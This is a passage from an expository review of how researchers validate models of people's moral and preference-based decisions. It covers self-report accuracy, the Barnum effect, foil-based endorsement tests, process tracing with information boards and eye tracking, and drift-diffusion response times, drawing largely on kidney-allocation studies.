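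It is uncertain why deciders are more accurate than observers. They might remember their own thinking, or they might apply theories about themselves that strangers lack, such as that they have always hated cramped rooms. Morris and colleagues found that observers similar to their decider in traits such as age and background were no more accurate than other observers, and that experience with renting or films did not help deciders. Both results are evidence against private theories being the whole explanation, though they don't rule them out. An accurate report is useful for validating a model however the person arrived at it. But a person who relies on a theory about herself will be wrong when her choices depart from it, and those are the cases in which a researcher most needs her report.

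The experiments may have made reporting easier than usual, because they presented the options in tables with many features, all labelled. Pachur (2022) found that when there were more features to consider, people more often used rules that don't trade them all off against one another, and a simple rule should be easier to describe. Morris and colleagues reply that participants with complicated weights were also fairly accurate. However, they had excluded almost a quarter of the 1,500 people they recruited, for reasons such as failing to understand the questions or admitting that they had paid little attention. Kidney surveys also use labelled tables and long lists of features, so in those respects the results should carry over. But people might have reason to be ashamed of their answers in a kidney survey, unlike in the experiments about homes and films.

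### Reports about generosity

Choices between one's own interests and other people's provide that reason. Carlson, Yu and Crockett, in *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, had people make 52 choices between money for themselves and money for the Red Cross. The model has one weight, α, for how much a dollar to the charity counts compared with a dollar to oneself:

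difference in value = own money − α × charity's money

Someone with an α of 0.5 would keep $3 rather than give $4, because 3 − 0.5 × 4 is positive, but would give $5 rather than keep $2, because 2 − 0.5 × 5 is negative. Participants reported their preference by moving the boundary between two coloured bars. They did the same for choices between two gift cards, which did not involve generosity.

For both kinds of choice, the reports correlated with the fitted weights at between .83 and .90. About half the participants also gave a report before choosing anything, and those reports were about as accurate as the later ones. Participants cannot have based these early reports on watching themselves choose in the experiment, though that may explain part of the accuracy in the studies of homes and films. But the test covers a single weight in a simple trade, so it doesn't show whether people know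 how they combine several moral considerations.

In *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023), Carlson and colleagues extended the method in five experiments with 2,191 people. People's reports of how much they wanted different outcomes again correlated strongly with the preferences their choices revealed, and were more accurate than observers' inferences. When the researchers experimentally changed people's social preferences, the reports changed too.

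They also found that people whose motives conflicted with their own standards tended to distort how much they had wanted to benefit others. In a kidney study, the person most likely to misreport would be someone who believes that a criminal record shouldn't count against a patient but whose choices penalise patients who have one. If she admits that the record mattered, her admission is stronger evidence than usual, because she had a motive to deny it.

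### Reported and fitted importance in kidney choices

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, compared people's self-reports with fitted models of their kidney allocation decisions. In each of up to five sessions, volunteers judged 60 pairs of patients, with each patient described by eight features. The main analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions with valid answers. The self-reports came from the 132 who completed all five. They scored how much each feature had counted for or against a patient, from −3 to 3, ranked the features by influence, and could explain their strategy in words.

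The researchers compared these answers with the importance of each feature in logistic models of each person's choices. They measured importance with Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among the features that contributed to it. They also grouped people by how consistently they answered repeated pairs and how much their fitted models changed between sessions.

The gap between reported scores and fitted importance was largest among people who answered repeated pairs most consistently. Keswani and colleagues think this is probably because these people decided on very few features but still reported that others had mattered. Slovic and Lichtenstein had described much the same habit in expert judges half a century earlier.

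The evidence is weak, however. The difference between the groups was borderline significant (p = .05), and the rankings and written descriptions showed no significant difference. The rankings could hardly have revealed this kind of overstatement, since everyone had to rank all eight features whether or not they had used them, but the written descriptions could have, because people were free to leave features out.

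People who reported extra features may also have been telling the truth. For the woman who looks at dependents only if the waiting times are equal, dependents would rarely affect her choices, because ties are uncommon when a computer draws patients at random. A logistic model would therefore give dependents little importance, but she could still say correctly that they came second. The objection to the older studies applies here too, because Keswani and colleagues compared everyone's reports with a model that adds up the effects of each feature.

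The wording of the question could also have contributed. The scale ran from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor of", and people might use it to say whether a feature should count. Someone who never considered alcohol use while choosing might still mark it as a point against a patient.

### Which version of the person does a report describe?

Reports and fitted weights can also disagree because the person has changed. Keswani and colleagues showed participants six pairs of patients twice in every session, shuffling the order of the features and the patients' positions so that participants would not recognise the repeats. On average, people reversed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

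Carelessness does not fully explain the reversals. They were more common on pairs that were close according to the person's own fitted weights, and among people who used many features. People's models also changed over the sessions. People who gave consistent answers to repeated pairs relied increasingly on their most important feature. In the least stable group, which contained 153 of the 404 people, the importance of different features shifted considerably from one session to the next. For one type of model, the error rate in this group was 16 percentage points higher than in the most stable group.

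People described their decisions at the end of the last session, on average more than eight days after they had started the first. Someone who began by weighing five features and ended by using one could accurately list either five or one, depending on which session they were describing. A model fitted to all their choices would blend the two strategies and might match neither answer. This is another way the consistent volunteers could have reported more features than their models contained without inventing any.

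A researcher could reduce the ambiguity by asking people about each session as it ends and comparing their answers with a model of that session alone, but the model would be less precise because it would use fewer choices. Morris and colleagues ran simulations and found that they needed many choices to measure a person's weights and rule across nine features. They settled on 100, whereas each kidney session had 60. Repeated questions might also change what people do next, as having to explain judgments apparently did in Baranowski's experiment with psychologists.

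Self-reports can also help explain why people's choices change, even if people don't know their exact weights. Someone who stops considering some features over time may be tired, or may have worked out what she cares about. An AI system trained on her choices should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices don't show which has happened, and they call for data on people's reasons. Answers such as "I stopped reading the rest" or "I decided the rest shouldn't matter" would help distinguish the two cases.

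A person's priorities can differ between tasks as well as between days. In *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026) asked people how much to punish negligent acts. The results were mixed, but most consistently, people choosing between cases relied mainly on the outcome, while people rating cases relied more on how negligent the act was. *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 people, found a similar instability in dilemmas about killing one person to save others. When people rated the cases separately, they judged directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few, but they reversed this order when they saw the cases together.

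In most comparisons of reported and fitted weights, the reports come from rating scales and the fitted weights come from choices. A man who rates negligence as his main concern might be describing quite accurately how he thinks about single cases, and a model of his choices between pairs of cases might also be accurate, even if its weights differ from his.

### When the yardstick is another model

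In all these studies, a report counts as accurate if it agrees with a fitted model. That is reasonable for studying self-knowledge, provided there are separate grounds for trusting the model. Validation reverses the comparison, using the report to test the model. Suppose a researcher cites Morris and colleagues to show that people's reports are reliable, then uses a volunteer's report to validate a weighted-sum model. The evidence for that model then depends partly on earlier reports having agreed with earlier models.

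The weights fitted to people's choices are not very stable either. Cash and Oppenheimer had 239 people choose among three homes 14 times, report the percentage weight they had given each of six features, and repeat both tasks a day or two later. (*Worth the Weight* has since given the same test to language models.) The weights people stated on the two occasions had an average correlation of .76, compared with only .47 for the fitted weights. Most of this difference seems to come from people choosing inconsistently. The researchers calculated that the correlation for the fitted weights would have been .75 if everyone had kept strictly to their first-day preferences.

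Stated and fitted weights from the same day had an average correlation of about .54. This was a harder test than the one that gave .80 for homes, because Cash and Oppenheimer correlated the weights across people, one feature at a time. Knowing that price matters to nearly everyone therefore couldn't raise the correlation. Both measures were also imperfectly reliable, which limits how strongly they can correlate. By the usual formula, the highest correlation to expect is about √(.76 × .47), or .60. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because anything peculiar to that day could affect both the report and the choices. Even so, people may know their weights considerably better than .54 suggests.

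Stated weights can be tested on new choices without treating the fitted weights as the truth. In the same study, the weights people stated on one day predicted their choices on the other day almost as well as the fitted weights did (about 81% versus about 83%, with 33% expected from guessing). However, the predictions from stated weights relied on the fitted model to identify which levels of a feature each person preferred. By Dawes's flat maximum, many other sets of weights would also have predicted nearly as well. The comparison also doesn't test the rule for combining features, because both sets of predictions added up weighted features.

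The best reply to the charge of circularity is that two independent methods seldom agree by accident. Lapses of attention distort choices, while forgetting and vanity distort reports, and these errors have no obvious reason to coincide. If dependents have no effect on a woman's choices, and she says unprompted that they didn't matter to her, the simplest explanation is that they didn't. The argument works well for weights, because people's reports of their own weights are more accurate than paid observers' estimates, which shows that the reports contain more than common knowledge.

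It is harder to assume that people's reports of their rules are independent of the model. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a volunteer decides by adding up weighted features. If 70% of people who add would say they do, and 20% of people who don't add would also say they do, then the volunteer's saying so raises the probability that she adds to 78%. But if half of the people who don't add would say they do, because of the common theory that careful people weigh everything, the same answer raises the probability only to 58%. In that case, the report and the model agree partly because both start from the idea that decisions are weighted sums.

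Morris and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as lower bounds because errors in the fitted models add noise, which hides some of what people know. That is right if the errors are random, but not if the models and the reports are wrong in the same direction. Fitting six rules reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a participant may use a seventh. For example, the researchers made sure that the two homes in each pair differed substantially on every feature. A participant who went down a list of features until she found one on which the homes differed would always have stopped at the first, and the analysis would have classed her as using only one feature.

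A stronger test is to change how people decide and check whether their reports change to match. The 2023 experiments on generosity did this for weights, and a fixed self-image can't easily explain the result because it would not have shifted with the weights. Morris and colleagues propose a similar test for choice processes more generally. Subtle visual cues can alter how people choose between options with several features, in ways that would be hard to guess beforehand. If people exposed to such cues could correctly describe the change, their accuracy would be hard to explain by a shared theory of good decisions or by a theory about themselves.

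## What does it prove when someone says a model describes them?

Asking people whether a model describes them is an appealing way to validate it, because someone who could never write down her own rule might still recognise it in a researcher's description. But people can also say yes while knowing very little about how they make moral decisions.

Take the woman who gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer and looks at dependents only to break a tie. A researcher fits a weighted sum to her choices and tells her, "Waiting time matters most to you, then dependents, then years of life gained. You weigh these up and pick the patient who comes out ahead." She says that sounds like her. She has agreed to both sentences, but only the first is true, because she never weighs one feature against another.

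### Four things she might mean

Even if she considered every word, her answer could mean any of the following:

- "This is how I decided." She compares the description with what she remembers doing.
- "I agree with its answers." She has seen which patients the model picks, and she would pick them too.
- "This is how I ought to decide." She approves of the rule.
- "That sounds plausible." She finds nothing in the description to object to.

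Someone who says a model describes her may mean only that she agrees with its answers. A researcher can check that better by testing the model on choices of hers that weren't used to fit it. She is making a claim about her decision process only if she means "this is how I decided," and she could still be wrong about that.

When someone says a model describes how they make moral decisions, it is easy to mistake their approval of the model for evidence that it describes them. Dancák argues in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2019) that people explain their moral judgments by justifying them, more or less independently of what caused them. On that view, a person who is told "you weigh everything up" may be considering whether that is a good way to decide, rather than whether they decide that way.

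One way to find out whether someone treats a model as a standard or as a description is to show her a choice in which she departed from it. She is treating it as a standard if she replies, "Then I made a mistake," and as a description if she replies, "Then that isn't what I do."

Approval can matter a great deal for policy. A hospital committee writing an allocation rule might reasonably prefer a rule its members approve of on reflection to one that copies their habits, which could include losing focus after comparing forty pairs. But approval is no evidence that a model captures how people make decisions, just as agreeing that you should read contracts before signing them is no evidence that you do.

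### Seeing the verdict first

Researchers usually test whether someone agrees with a model by showing them its answers, which can change the person's opinion. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 dilemmas, mostly about sacrificing one person to save several. A control group answered without any influence. In a second group, each participant joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. The other two groups heard recordings of a synthetic voice that they thought was an AI system. One of these groups heard only a verdict, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against the usual view.

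The AI's verdicts with reasons swayed people about as much as the unanimous group of actors did, and significantly more than its verdicts alone. Among participants who faced the actors, 56% of the answers they gave aloud differed from what they wrote on a private form, compared with 2.6% among those who heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the people who heard the AI's reasons had really changed their minds, whereas many of those who faced the actors were just going along.

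That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence. Each group had only about 40 people, and nobody recorded what participants thought before they heard the voice. The result also depends on reading the conformity index as distance from the scripted answers, although the paper describes its baseline as derived from the control group. But the risk for validation is real, because giving participants a decision model's explanations exposes them to the same kind of influence as the more persuasive voice. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons said afterwards, "I felt that the authorship was mine." Such a person could sincerely endorse a model whose explanations had just changed her mind.

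Researchers can protect the measure of agreement by collecting a person's own answers to the test cases before showing her the model's, but a well-written explanation could still change her memory of how she decided.

### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People can also say a description fits them because it is true of nearly everybody. For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about topics such as their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it, but all the sketches were identical. They contained 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book sold at a newsstand.

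The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or 5. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

Many of them were probably right, since most people do criticise themselves. Forer pointed out that people differ less in which traits they have than in how strong those traits are, so they tell us little by agreeing that they have a trait. He called asking clients to confirm their own test results "personal validation", and he thought it a fallacy because it requires clients to understand other people as well as themselves. A kidney volunteer faces the same difficulty. "You care about several things, but some count for much more than others" would describe both someone who adds up points and someone who works down a list. She couldn't tell that the sentence fits both without knowing how other people decide.

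Forer's students also treated partial agreement as agreement with the whole. Their opinion of the questionnaire did not depend on how many statements they had accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4. Similarly, a volunteer who recognises her priorities in a model's summary may accept, without much thought, the sentence saying that she adds them up.

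Asking about each part separately should help, as Forer suggested. His students were more selective about single statements. All but one agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

Psychologists call people's readiness to accept generic descriptions of themselves the Barnum effect, and it also occurs when the descriptions come from a computer. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took a short fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work. The test did not involve AI or how people make decisions, but a participant in a kidney study would see her fitted model in much the same way, as a computer's conclusions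 about her after she had answered some questions.

Showing people a false description beside the true one can reveal whether they can tell the two apart. In *Science versus the stars* (2008), 52 students tried to pick out their own personality summary from a pair in which the other was bogus. They did better than chance when the summaries came from an established personality questionnaire, but not when they came from astrological charts. Yet the students' accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both kinds of summary, so ratings alone would have made the astrological summaries look informative.

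### How much a "yes" should count

A foil is a wrong model shown beside the right one to test whether the person can tell them apart. A medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people is of little use if it also comes back positive for 70% of healthy ones. Similarly, a person's endorsement of a model is little evidence that it's right if people endorse foils almost as often.

Suppose a researcher shows 100 people a correct model of how they decide and another 100 people a wrong one, then asks whether the model describes them. In the first group 90 say "yes", and in the second 70 do. Of the 160 people who said "yes", 90 had seen a correct model, which is 56%. So if the researcher initially thinks a model is as likely to be right as wrong, hearing "yes" from one person should raise that probability from 50% to only 56%.

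Now suppose people see both models side by side, and 80% pick the correct one while 20% pick the foil. The same calculation gives 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%.

| Procedure (invented figures) | Chosen or accepted if correct | Chosen or accepted if wrong | Probability correct after "yes" | Probability correct after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model shown alone | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Two models shown together | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

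People accept the correct model more often when they see it alone, but their acceptance is weaker evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, which is 1.3 in the first row and 4 in the second. In the first row, a "no" is more informative than a "yes" because participants agree with most things. A researcher who reports only that 90% of participants endorsed the model has left out the other rate, which readers need to interpret that figure.

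The side-by-side calculation assumes that one of the two models is right. If both are wrong, a person who has to choose will still pick one, so it makes sense to let her answer "neither".

What a correct answer can prove also depends on the foil. If the foil describes obesity as mattering most to the woman with the list, she can reject it by knowing her priorities. A test of whether she knows the steps she follows needs two descriptions that name the same features in the same order, at the same length and in the same reasonable tone. In one description, she would stop at the first difference, and in the other she would weigh all the features together. Far fewer than 80% of people might pass that test, because people report their weights much more accurately than their rules.

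Nobody knows the true acceptance rates for models of moral decisions. To measure them, researchers would need people whose rules they already knew. They could teach volunteers different rules, have them apply those rules to sixty pairs of patients, and then ask them to choose between descriptions. This test would at least detect a procedure that doesn't work, but it would probably overstate how well a working one performs, because people should find it easier to recognise a rule they have just learned in words than one they have never put into words.

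### Finding one's own policy among other people's

Real people's policies make good foils because each one is a way somebody actually decides. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, built on an experiment they published in 1989. Clare Harries describes both in a doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995). Participants judged the attractiveness of job offers or potential room-mates, and the researchers fitted weights to each person's judgments. Participants then tried to pick out their own weights from among those of fellow participants, and they succeeded much more often than chance.

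The results also show why recognizing one's own policy is a different test from comparing reported weights with fitted ones. Reported and fitted weights had an average correlation of .69 when the options' twelve features varied independently, and .92 when the features were correlated with one another. Yet people were better at finding their own policy when the features were independent. Harries suggests this is probably because participants differed more in that condition. The judgments of any two people had an average correlation of .41, compared with .58 when the features were correlated. If everybody has similar weights, a person can report hers very accurately and still be unable to tell them from a stranger's.

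Harries ran a similar test with British family doctors, who had earlier judged whether to prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients. An average of ten months later, each doctor looked at twelve bar charts of weights, including their own, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. A doctor who guessed would include the right chart 25% of the time. Seventeen of 30 doctors (57%) included it for drugs that lower cholesterol and other blood fats, and 12 of 30 (40%) did for drugs that prevent migraine. Only one of eight did on a third task, but eight doctors are too few to show much.

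These figures allow a rough diagnostic calculation with real data. For the lipid drugs, doctors put their own chart in their top three 57% of the time, and each of the other eleven charts about 22% of the time. If a researcher thought a chart was equally likely to be the doctor's or somebody else's, seeing the doctor pick it would raise the probability that it was the doctor's from 50% to about 72%. For the migraine drugs, the probability would rise to 63%. A pick is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to be confident about any one doctor.

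The doctors also tried to find their own stated policy among charts of the weights that they and their colleagues had stated. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), the published report of the study, reports that they did no better at this than at finding their fitted policy. This is odd, since the fitted policy was a statistician's estimate and not something they had said themselves. Perhaps the doctors had forgotten what they said, or found charts with a dozen or so bars hard to read. Either would mean that some doctors who failed to identify their fitted policy knew how they prescribed but couldn't recognize it in a chart.

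Harries notes that doctors who found the right chart could have relied on a few features that they knew were distinctive. For example, a doctor who knew that she paid unusual attention to smoking could have chosen the chart with the tallest bar for smoking, without knowing whether the other bars were right. Every chart also showed a set of weights to be added up, so no doctor could have rejected the idea that she decides by adding up weighted factors.

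Another of Harries's tasks also gives some evidence about what the doctors were recognising. Thirty of them uncovered facts about each patient one at a time on a screen. A typical doctor uncovered six or seven facts, but only about four detectably affected prescribing. Among the 19 doctors whose policies had stayed stable, earlier ratings of each fact's importance correlated .65 on average with how often they looked at it. Those ratings correlated less with the fitted weights, at .46 on the same task and .55 on the task the doctors had been rating.

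If doctors know which facts they read better than which facts they use, a wrong model that includes every fact they read could seem more familiar than a correct model that includes only four. Doctors would then be biased towards endorsing models with too many features.

### Choosing between two models of oneself

The participants in *WeBuildAI* also chose between models, but both were meant to describe the same person. They were donors, recipients, volunteers and staff connected with a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food. Each began by answering 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, and a computer learned a weighted sum from the answers. Each participant who continued then wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for factors such as poverty, travel time and how recently an organisation had received food. Thirteen people then answered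 another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the learned model.

In the last step, a researcher spent 60 to 90 minutes going through both models with each person. The models were shown as graphs labelled X and Y, so participants did not know which was which. Of the 15 people who chose the model that better represented their thinking, 10 picked the learned model and 5 picked the rule they had written.

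This comparison is much more careful than asking, "Does this describe you?" Hiding the labels prevented people from picking their own rule out of loyalty. But a participant's choice could still mean several things. The researcher showed participants every test question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answer, so people could pick the model whose answers they liked. The learned models predicted 83% of new answers correctly on average, compared with 78% for the hand-written rules. For many people, the learned model was also the one they had finished most recently, so they may have chosen it because it reflected their latest opinions.

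One manager of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule over a learned model, even though the rule predicted only 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%. He believed that policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers, so he was endorsing the rule as the way he ought to decide. The charity had good reason to respect his choice, since it was asking him what its policy should be. But a psychologist who took his choice as a description of how he had answered the questions would have picked the worse predictor.

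The other four who preferred their own rules said that these gave proper weight to what mattered and excluded what didn't. Their learned models contained rules they disagreed with, such as giving steadily more credit to larger organisations. The models may have been wrong about these people, or they may have captured a habit the people disapproved of. One volunteer at first favoured large organisations in some answers and small ones in others, then decided while writing the rule that size shouldn't matter. A model trained on the early answers could have described them accurately, and the volunteer could still have been right to reject it as a guide to future donations.

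No participant saw a comparison model built from another person's answers. Both models also gave points to each feature and added them up, so the 15 choices can't show whether anyone decides by adding.

### Preferring a summary that predicts no better

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) report the largest test of whether the models people endorse also make better predictions, in *From Weights to Words*. They ran one experiment on everyday moral dilemmas with 450 people and another on films with 449. Their method turns a fitted model into sentences that a person can read and correct.

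A language model read pairs of options and listed reasons for choosing each one, then condensed the reasons into ten named dimensions. For dilemmas these included moral integrity, privacy and respect for tradition, and for films they included humour, suspense and emotional depth. A second program represented each option as a long list of numbers, and the researchers worked out which patterns in those numbers corresponded to each dimension. They could then fit ten weights to a person's choices with the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

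Every participant made 20 choices. The question was either "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" or "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions:

- Choices only: participants just chose. The researchers compared a model based on the ten named dimensions with one based on ten random patterns in the numbers.
- Affirm or remove: after each choice, participants saw three statements that the model had inferred from it, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and kept or removed each one.
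- Category select: participants could instead change the strength of each statement on a five-step scale. For films, this ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The model's own guess was already selected.

In the two conditions with statements, the researchers compared a model that used both the choices and the feedback with one that used only the choices. Participants in these conditions read a summary of each model, which ranked the dimensions from most to least valued, and said which they preferred. Participants in all three conditions rated the accuracy of one prediction from each model. For these predictions, the researchers used new pairs where possible and gave priority to pairs on which the models disagreed.

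The table shows the first model's advantage in each comparison. Accuracy is in percentage points. Preferences are average ratings, where zero means no preference. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Experiment and condition | People | Accuracy, re-tuned settings | Accuracy, original settings | Preference for summary | Preference for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
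| Dilemmas, choices only | 153 | +8.1 | +7.3 | not analysed | +1.46 |
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, category select | 151 | +2.3 | +1.1* | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, choices only | 152 | +6.8 | +4.6 | not analysed | +2.17 |
| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | −0.7* | +0.1* | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, category select | 146 | +2.6 | +0.5* | +1.37 | +0.52 |

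On dilemmas with the re-tuned settings, people preferred the summaries that included their feedback, and the feedback improved predictions of held-back choices. In the film condition where people affirmed or removed statements, participants clearly preferred the summary that included their feedback (+1.07), but the feedback did not make predictions more accurate (−0.7 points).

The two accuracy columns differ because the researchers adjusted the models after the experiment, mainly by changing how much weight feedback carried relative to choices. They tuned these settings on some participants and tested them on others, which is a fair test of how well the method can predict. But the participants had judged summaries produced with the original settings, so their preferences should be compared with the original accuracy figures. In those figures, feedback significantly improved accuracy in only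 one of the four conditions that used it, yet people preferred the summary with feedback in all four. Their preference was strongest for films, where the gain in accuracy was closest to zero.

Participants had reason to like these summaries because they had helped to write them. Someone who has repeatedly selected "love" for suspense will find suspense near the top of one summary and perhaps not the other. She can recognise her own answers without knowing whether suspense affects her choices. Some of those answers may have started as the model's guesses, which she could leave in place. People have defended reversed survey answers as their own, so participants might also accept a model's guess with little resistance.

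The feedback still helped, especially when the model had seen only a few choices. Its advantage shrank as more came in, as one would expect if people were telling the model something true about themselves that it would otherwise have had to learn from their choices. The film result doesn't prove that the preferred summaries were wrong, because quite different weights can predict almost equally well. A summary could therefore describe someone's tastes better without a measurable gain in accuracy over 20 choices. But the result does show that people's preference for a summary can't replace the accuracy test.

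When participants rated single predictions, seeing what the model predicted could also have influenced their judgment of whether it was accurate. Letting them choose first would have been safer.

As in *WeBuildAI*, all the models added up weighted dimensions, and the summaries described what a person valued without saying how she combined it.

The researchers could test whether a participant knows her own priorities or only recognizes her own edits. They could copy the summary that includes her feedback, swap two dimensions that her choices show to have very different weights, and present both versions a week or two later, when she has forgotten most of what she clicked. If she picked the unaltered version, her answer would be better evidence that she knows what she values. To learn whether she also knows how she decides, they would have to keep the dimensions in place and change only the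 sentence describing how she combines them.

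## What can attention, timing and brain activity show about the process?

Researchers can also study how a person decides without asking her anything. In process tracing, they record what she does while she decides, such as which facts she looks at, in what order and for how long. The record doesn't depend on what she believes about her own mind, so researchers can use it to check her reports. But they still have to infer her mental steps from it.

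### Boards that hide the facts

In the 1970s, researchers wrote each fact on a card, put the cards in envelopes and noted which envelopes people opened. Mouselab does the same on a computer. It shows a table of closed boxes, and moving the pointer onto a box reveals the fact inside. According to MouselabWEB's *Monitoring information acquisition processes on the Web*, researchers have used the tool to study financial analysts, submarine commanders and consumers.

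A board for the kidney pair at the start would have ten boxes, one for each of the five features of each patient. Different rules for combining the features predict different ways of searching the boxes.

| Rule | Boxes opened | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Use waiting time alone | 2 | both waiting times, then stop |
| Work down a list: waiting time, dependents, years gained | 2, or more after a tie | one feature at a time, stopping at the first difference |
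| Count the features that favour each patient | 6 to 10 | one feature at a time, until one patient can't be overtaken |
| Add up weighted points for all five features | 10 | often all of one patient, then all of the other |

Recording which boxes people open on an information board can distinguish between rules that predict the same choices. For example, a model that adds up weighted scores on the same three features can match every choice of the woman with the list, if the weights differ enough. But she would open only two boxes for most pairs, while someone who actually calculated the sum would need to open six.

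The number of boxes a person opens is better evidence than the order, because someone who adds can also compare the patients one feature at a time and add up the differences, which gives the same result.

A box that stays closed is the most informative result. If a volunteer never opens the boxes for dependents, the numbers inside can't have affected her choice, although she might have assumed that both patients were typical. A think-aloud report that doesn't mention dependents can't establish this. Opening a box is much weaker evidence that she used the number, because she may read it and give it no weight. The family doctors in Harries's study, for example, uncovered more facts than they detectably used. The board also can't show how she uses a number. Someone who gives a point per dependent would open the same boxes as someone who asks only whether there are any.

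The board can also change the process. Uncovering a box takes more effort than glancing at a number, and people choosing between apartments or gambles searched more systematically with Mouselab than when an eye tracker followed their gaze. They also made different choices. A volunteer who would normally take in a whole profile at a glance might work down a list instead to save effort. Researchers could check for this by having her judge some pairs with the boxes open and comparing the weights fitted to those judgments with the weights fitted to the rest.

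Records of the decision process, such as eye movements, can be evidence against every model a researcher has considered, whereas comparing the models' accuracy only shows which one predicts best. *Multi-attribute, multi-alternative models of choice* (2017) compared weighted sums, heuristics and models that accumulate evidence over time. Weighted sums and accumulation models predicted choices between gambles better than the heuristics did, but none of the models' predictions about how people search for information fully matched the recorded eye and mouse movements.

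### Where people look during a moral choice

An eye tracker records gaze with a camera while all the facts stay visible, so looking takes almost no effort. *Cognitive processes in social and moral decision making* (Rahal, 2018) reports an experiment in which 104 people saw a donation that would pay for one child's cataract operation. They could leave it with that child or move it to pay for operations on two, three or four other children. The researchers actually carried out one participant's choice.

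Participants had earlier answered ten hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Rahal used the answers to place each participant on a scale from deontological (following rules, such as not taking away what someone has been given) to utilitarian (producing the best outcome overall). The more utilitarian participants looked more at which child already had the donation, and the more deontological ones looked more at the costs of the operations, which was the opposite of what Rahal expected.

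Rahal concludes that deontological decision makers reason in a more complicated way than people usually suppose. This conclusion may be right, but it assumes that people look most at what matters most to them. A participant who has already decided to help as many children as possible has little reason to study the costs. One who is reluctant to take an operation away from a child may study the costs closely to see whether the gain could justify doing so. Her gaze would then show what she was unsure about, and she might have only glanced at the fact that decided her choice.

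People may also look longest at the option they reject. In *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations*, a virtual-reality study, participants tended to look longer at the person who would be killed. The researchers suggest that participants were reassuring themselves that their decision was right. Predictions that treated longer gaze as a sign of preference would have been wrong for many of these choices.

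Civai, Capraro and Polonio (2025), in *The role of attention and frames on third-party punishment and compensation choices*, tested whether shifting people's gaze changes their choices. Participants saw that one player had taken money from another, and they could spend their own money to punish the offender or compensate the victim. Among 36 people in a laboratory, those who looked more at the offender's payoff punished more often, with correlations of .68 when the payoffs appeared as piles of coins and .60 when they appeared as numbers. Among 201 people whose webcams tracked their eyes, the correlations were about .25.

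The coins were meant to attract attention to the offender, whose pile was visibly taller. They did draw people's eyes towards him, but they did not make people significantly more likely to punish in either experiment. In the laboratory, people who punished spent slightly more when they saw coins. Much of the correlation between looking at the offender and punishing him must therefore have another explanation, and the obvious one is that people who want to punish an offender look at him.

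Withholding information had a larger effect. In three more experiments, participants saw only one player's payoff. When they could choose which to reveal, they preferred the offender's and then tended to punish. When the researchers showed them the victim's payoff at random, they no longer preferred to punish. A kidney board also lets people decide after seeing only part of the information, so the facts they open first could influence the outcome.

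### Why close choices take longer

Response times provide another kind of evidence. The drift-diffusion model, which Cousins and colleagues included in their comparison, treats a decision as a running total of evidence. At each moment the total changes a little:

new total = old total + drift + noise

The total starts at zero if the person has no initial leaning. The drift pushes it steadily towards the better option, while the noise moves it randomly. The person chooses patient A when the total reaches an upper threshold and patient B when it reaches a lower one. When the patients are nearly equal, the drift is weak, so the total takes longer to reach either threshold.

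Suppose the drift is proportional to the difference between the patients' scores. The chance of choosing each patient then follows the same logistic formula as before, which helps explain why the drift-diffusion model and logistic regression predicted the kidney choices about equally well. But the drift-diffusion model also predicts how long the choice will take:

average time = time for a tie × tanh(lead / 2) / (lead / 2)

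Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and the lead is the difference between the scores. If a tie takes ten seconds of deliberation on average, the predictions are as follows.

| Lead | Chance of choosing the leader | Average deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 seconds |
| 0.3 | 57% | 9.9 seconds |
| 3 | 95% | 6.0 seconds |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.3 seconds |

Response times can therefore help distinguish a person who adds from one who works down a list, even on pairs where both would pick the same patient. Suppose the person who adds uses the invented weights from the first kidney example, 0.2 points per year of waiting, 0.9 per dependent and 0.1 per year of life gained. In one pair, A has waited six years longer, but B has one more dependent and would gain two more years of life. A leads by only 0.1, so the person who adds should be slow. The woman with the list should be quick, because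 waiting time, the first feature on her list, settles it. In another pair, the waiting times are equal, and A has three more dependents and would gain three more years of life. A now leads by 3, so the person who adds should be faster than before, while the woman should be slower because she has to check her second feature.

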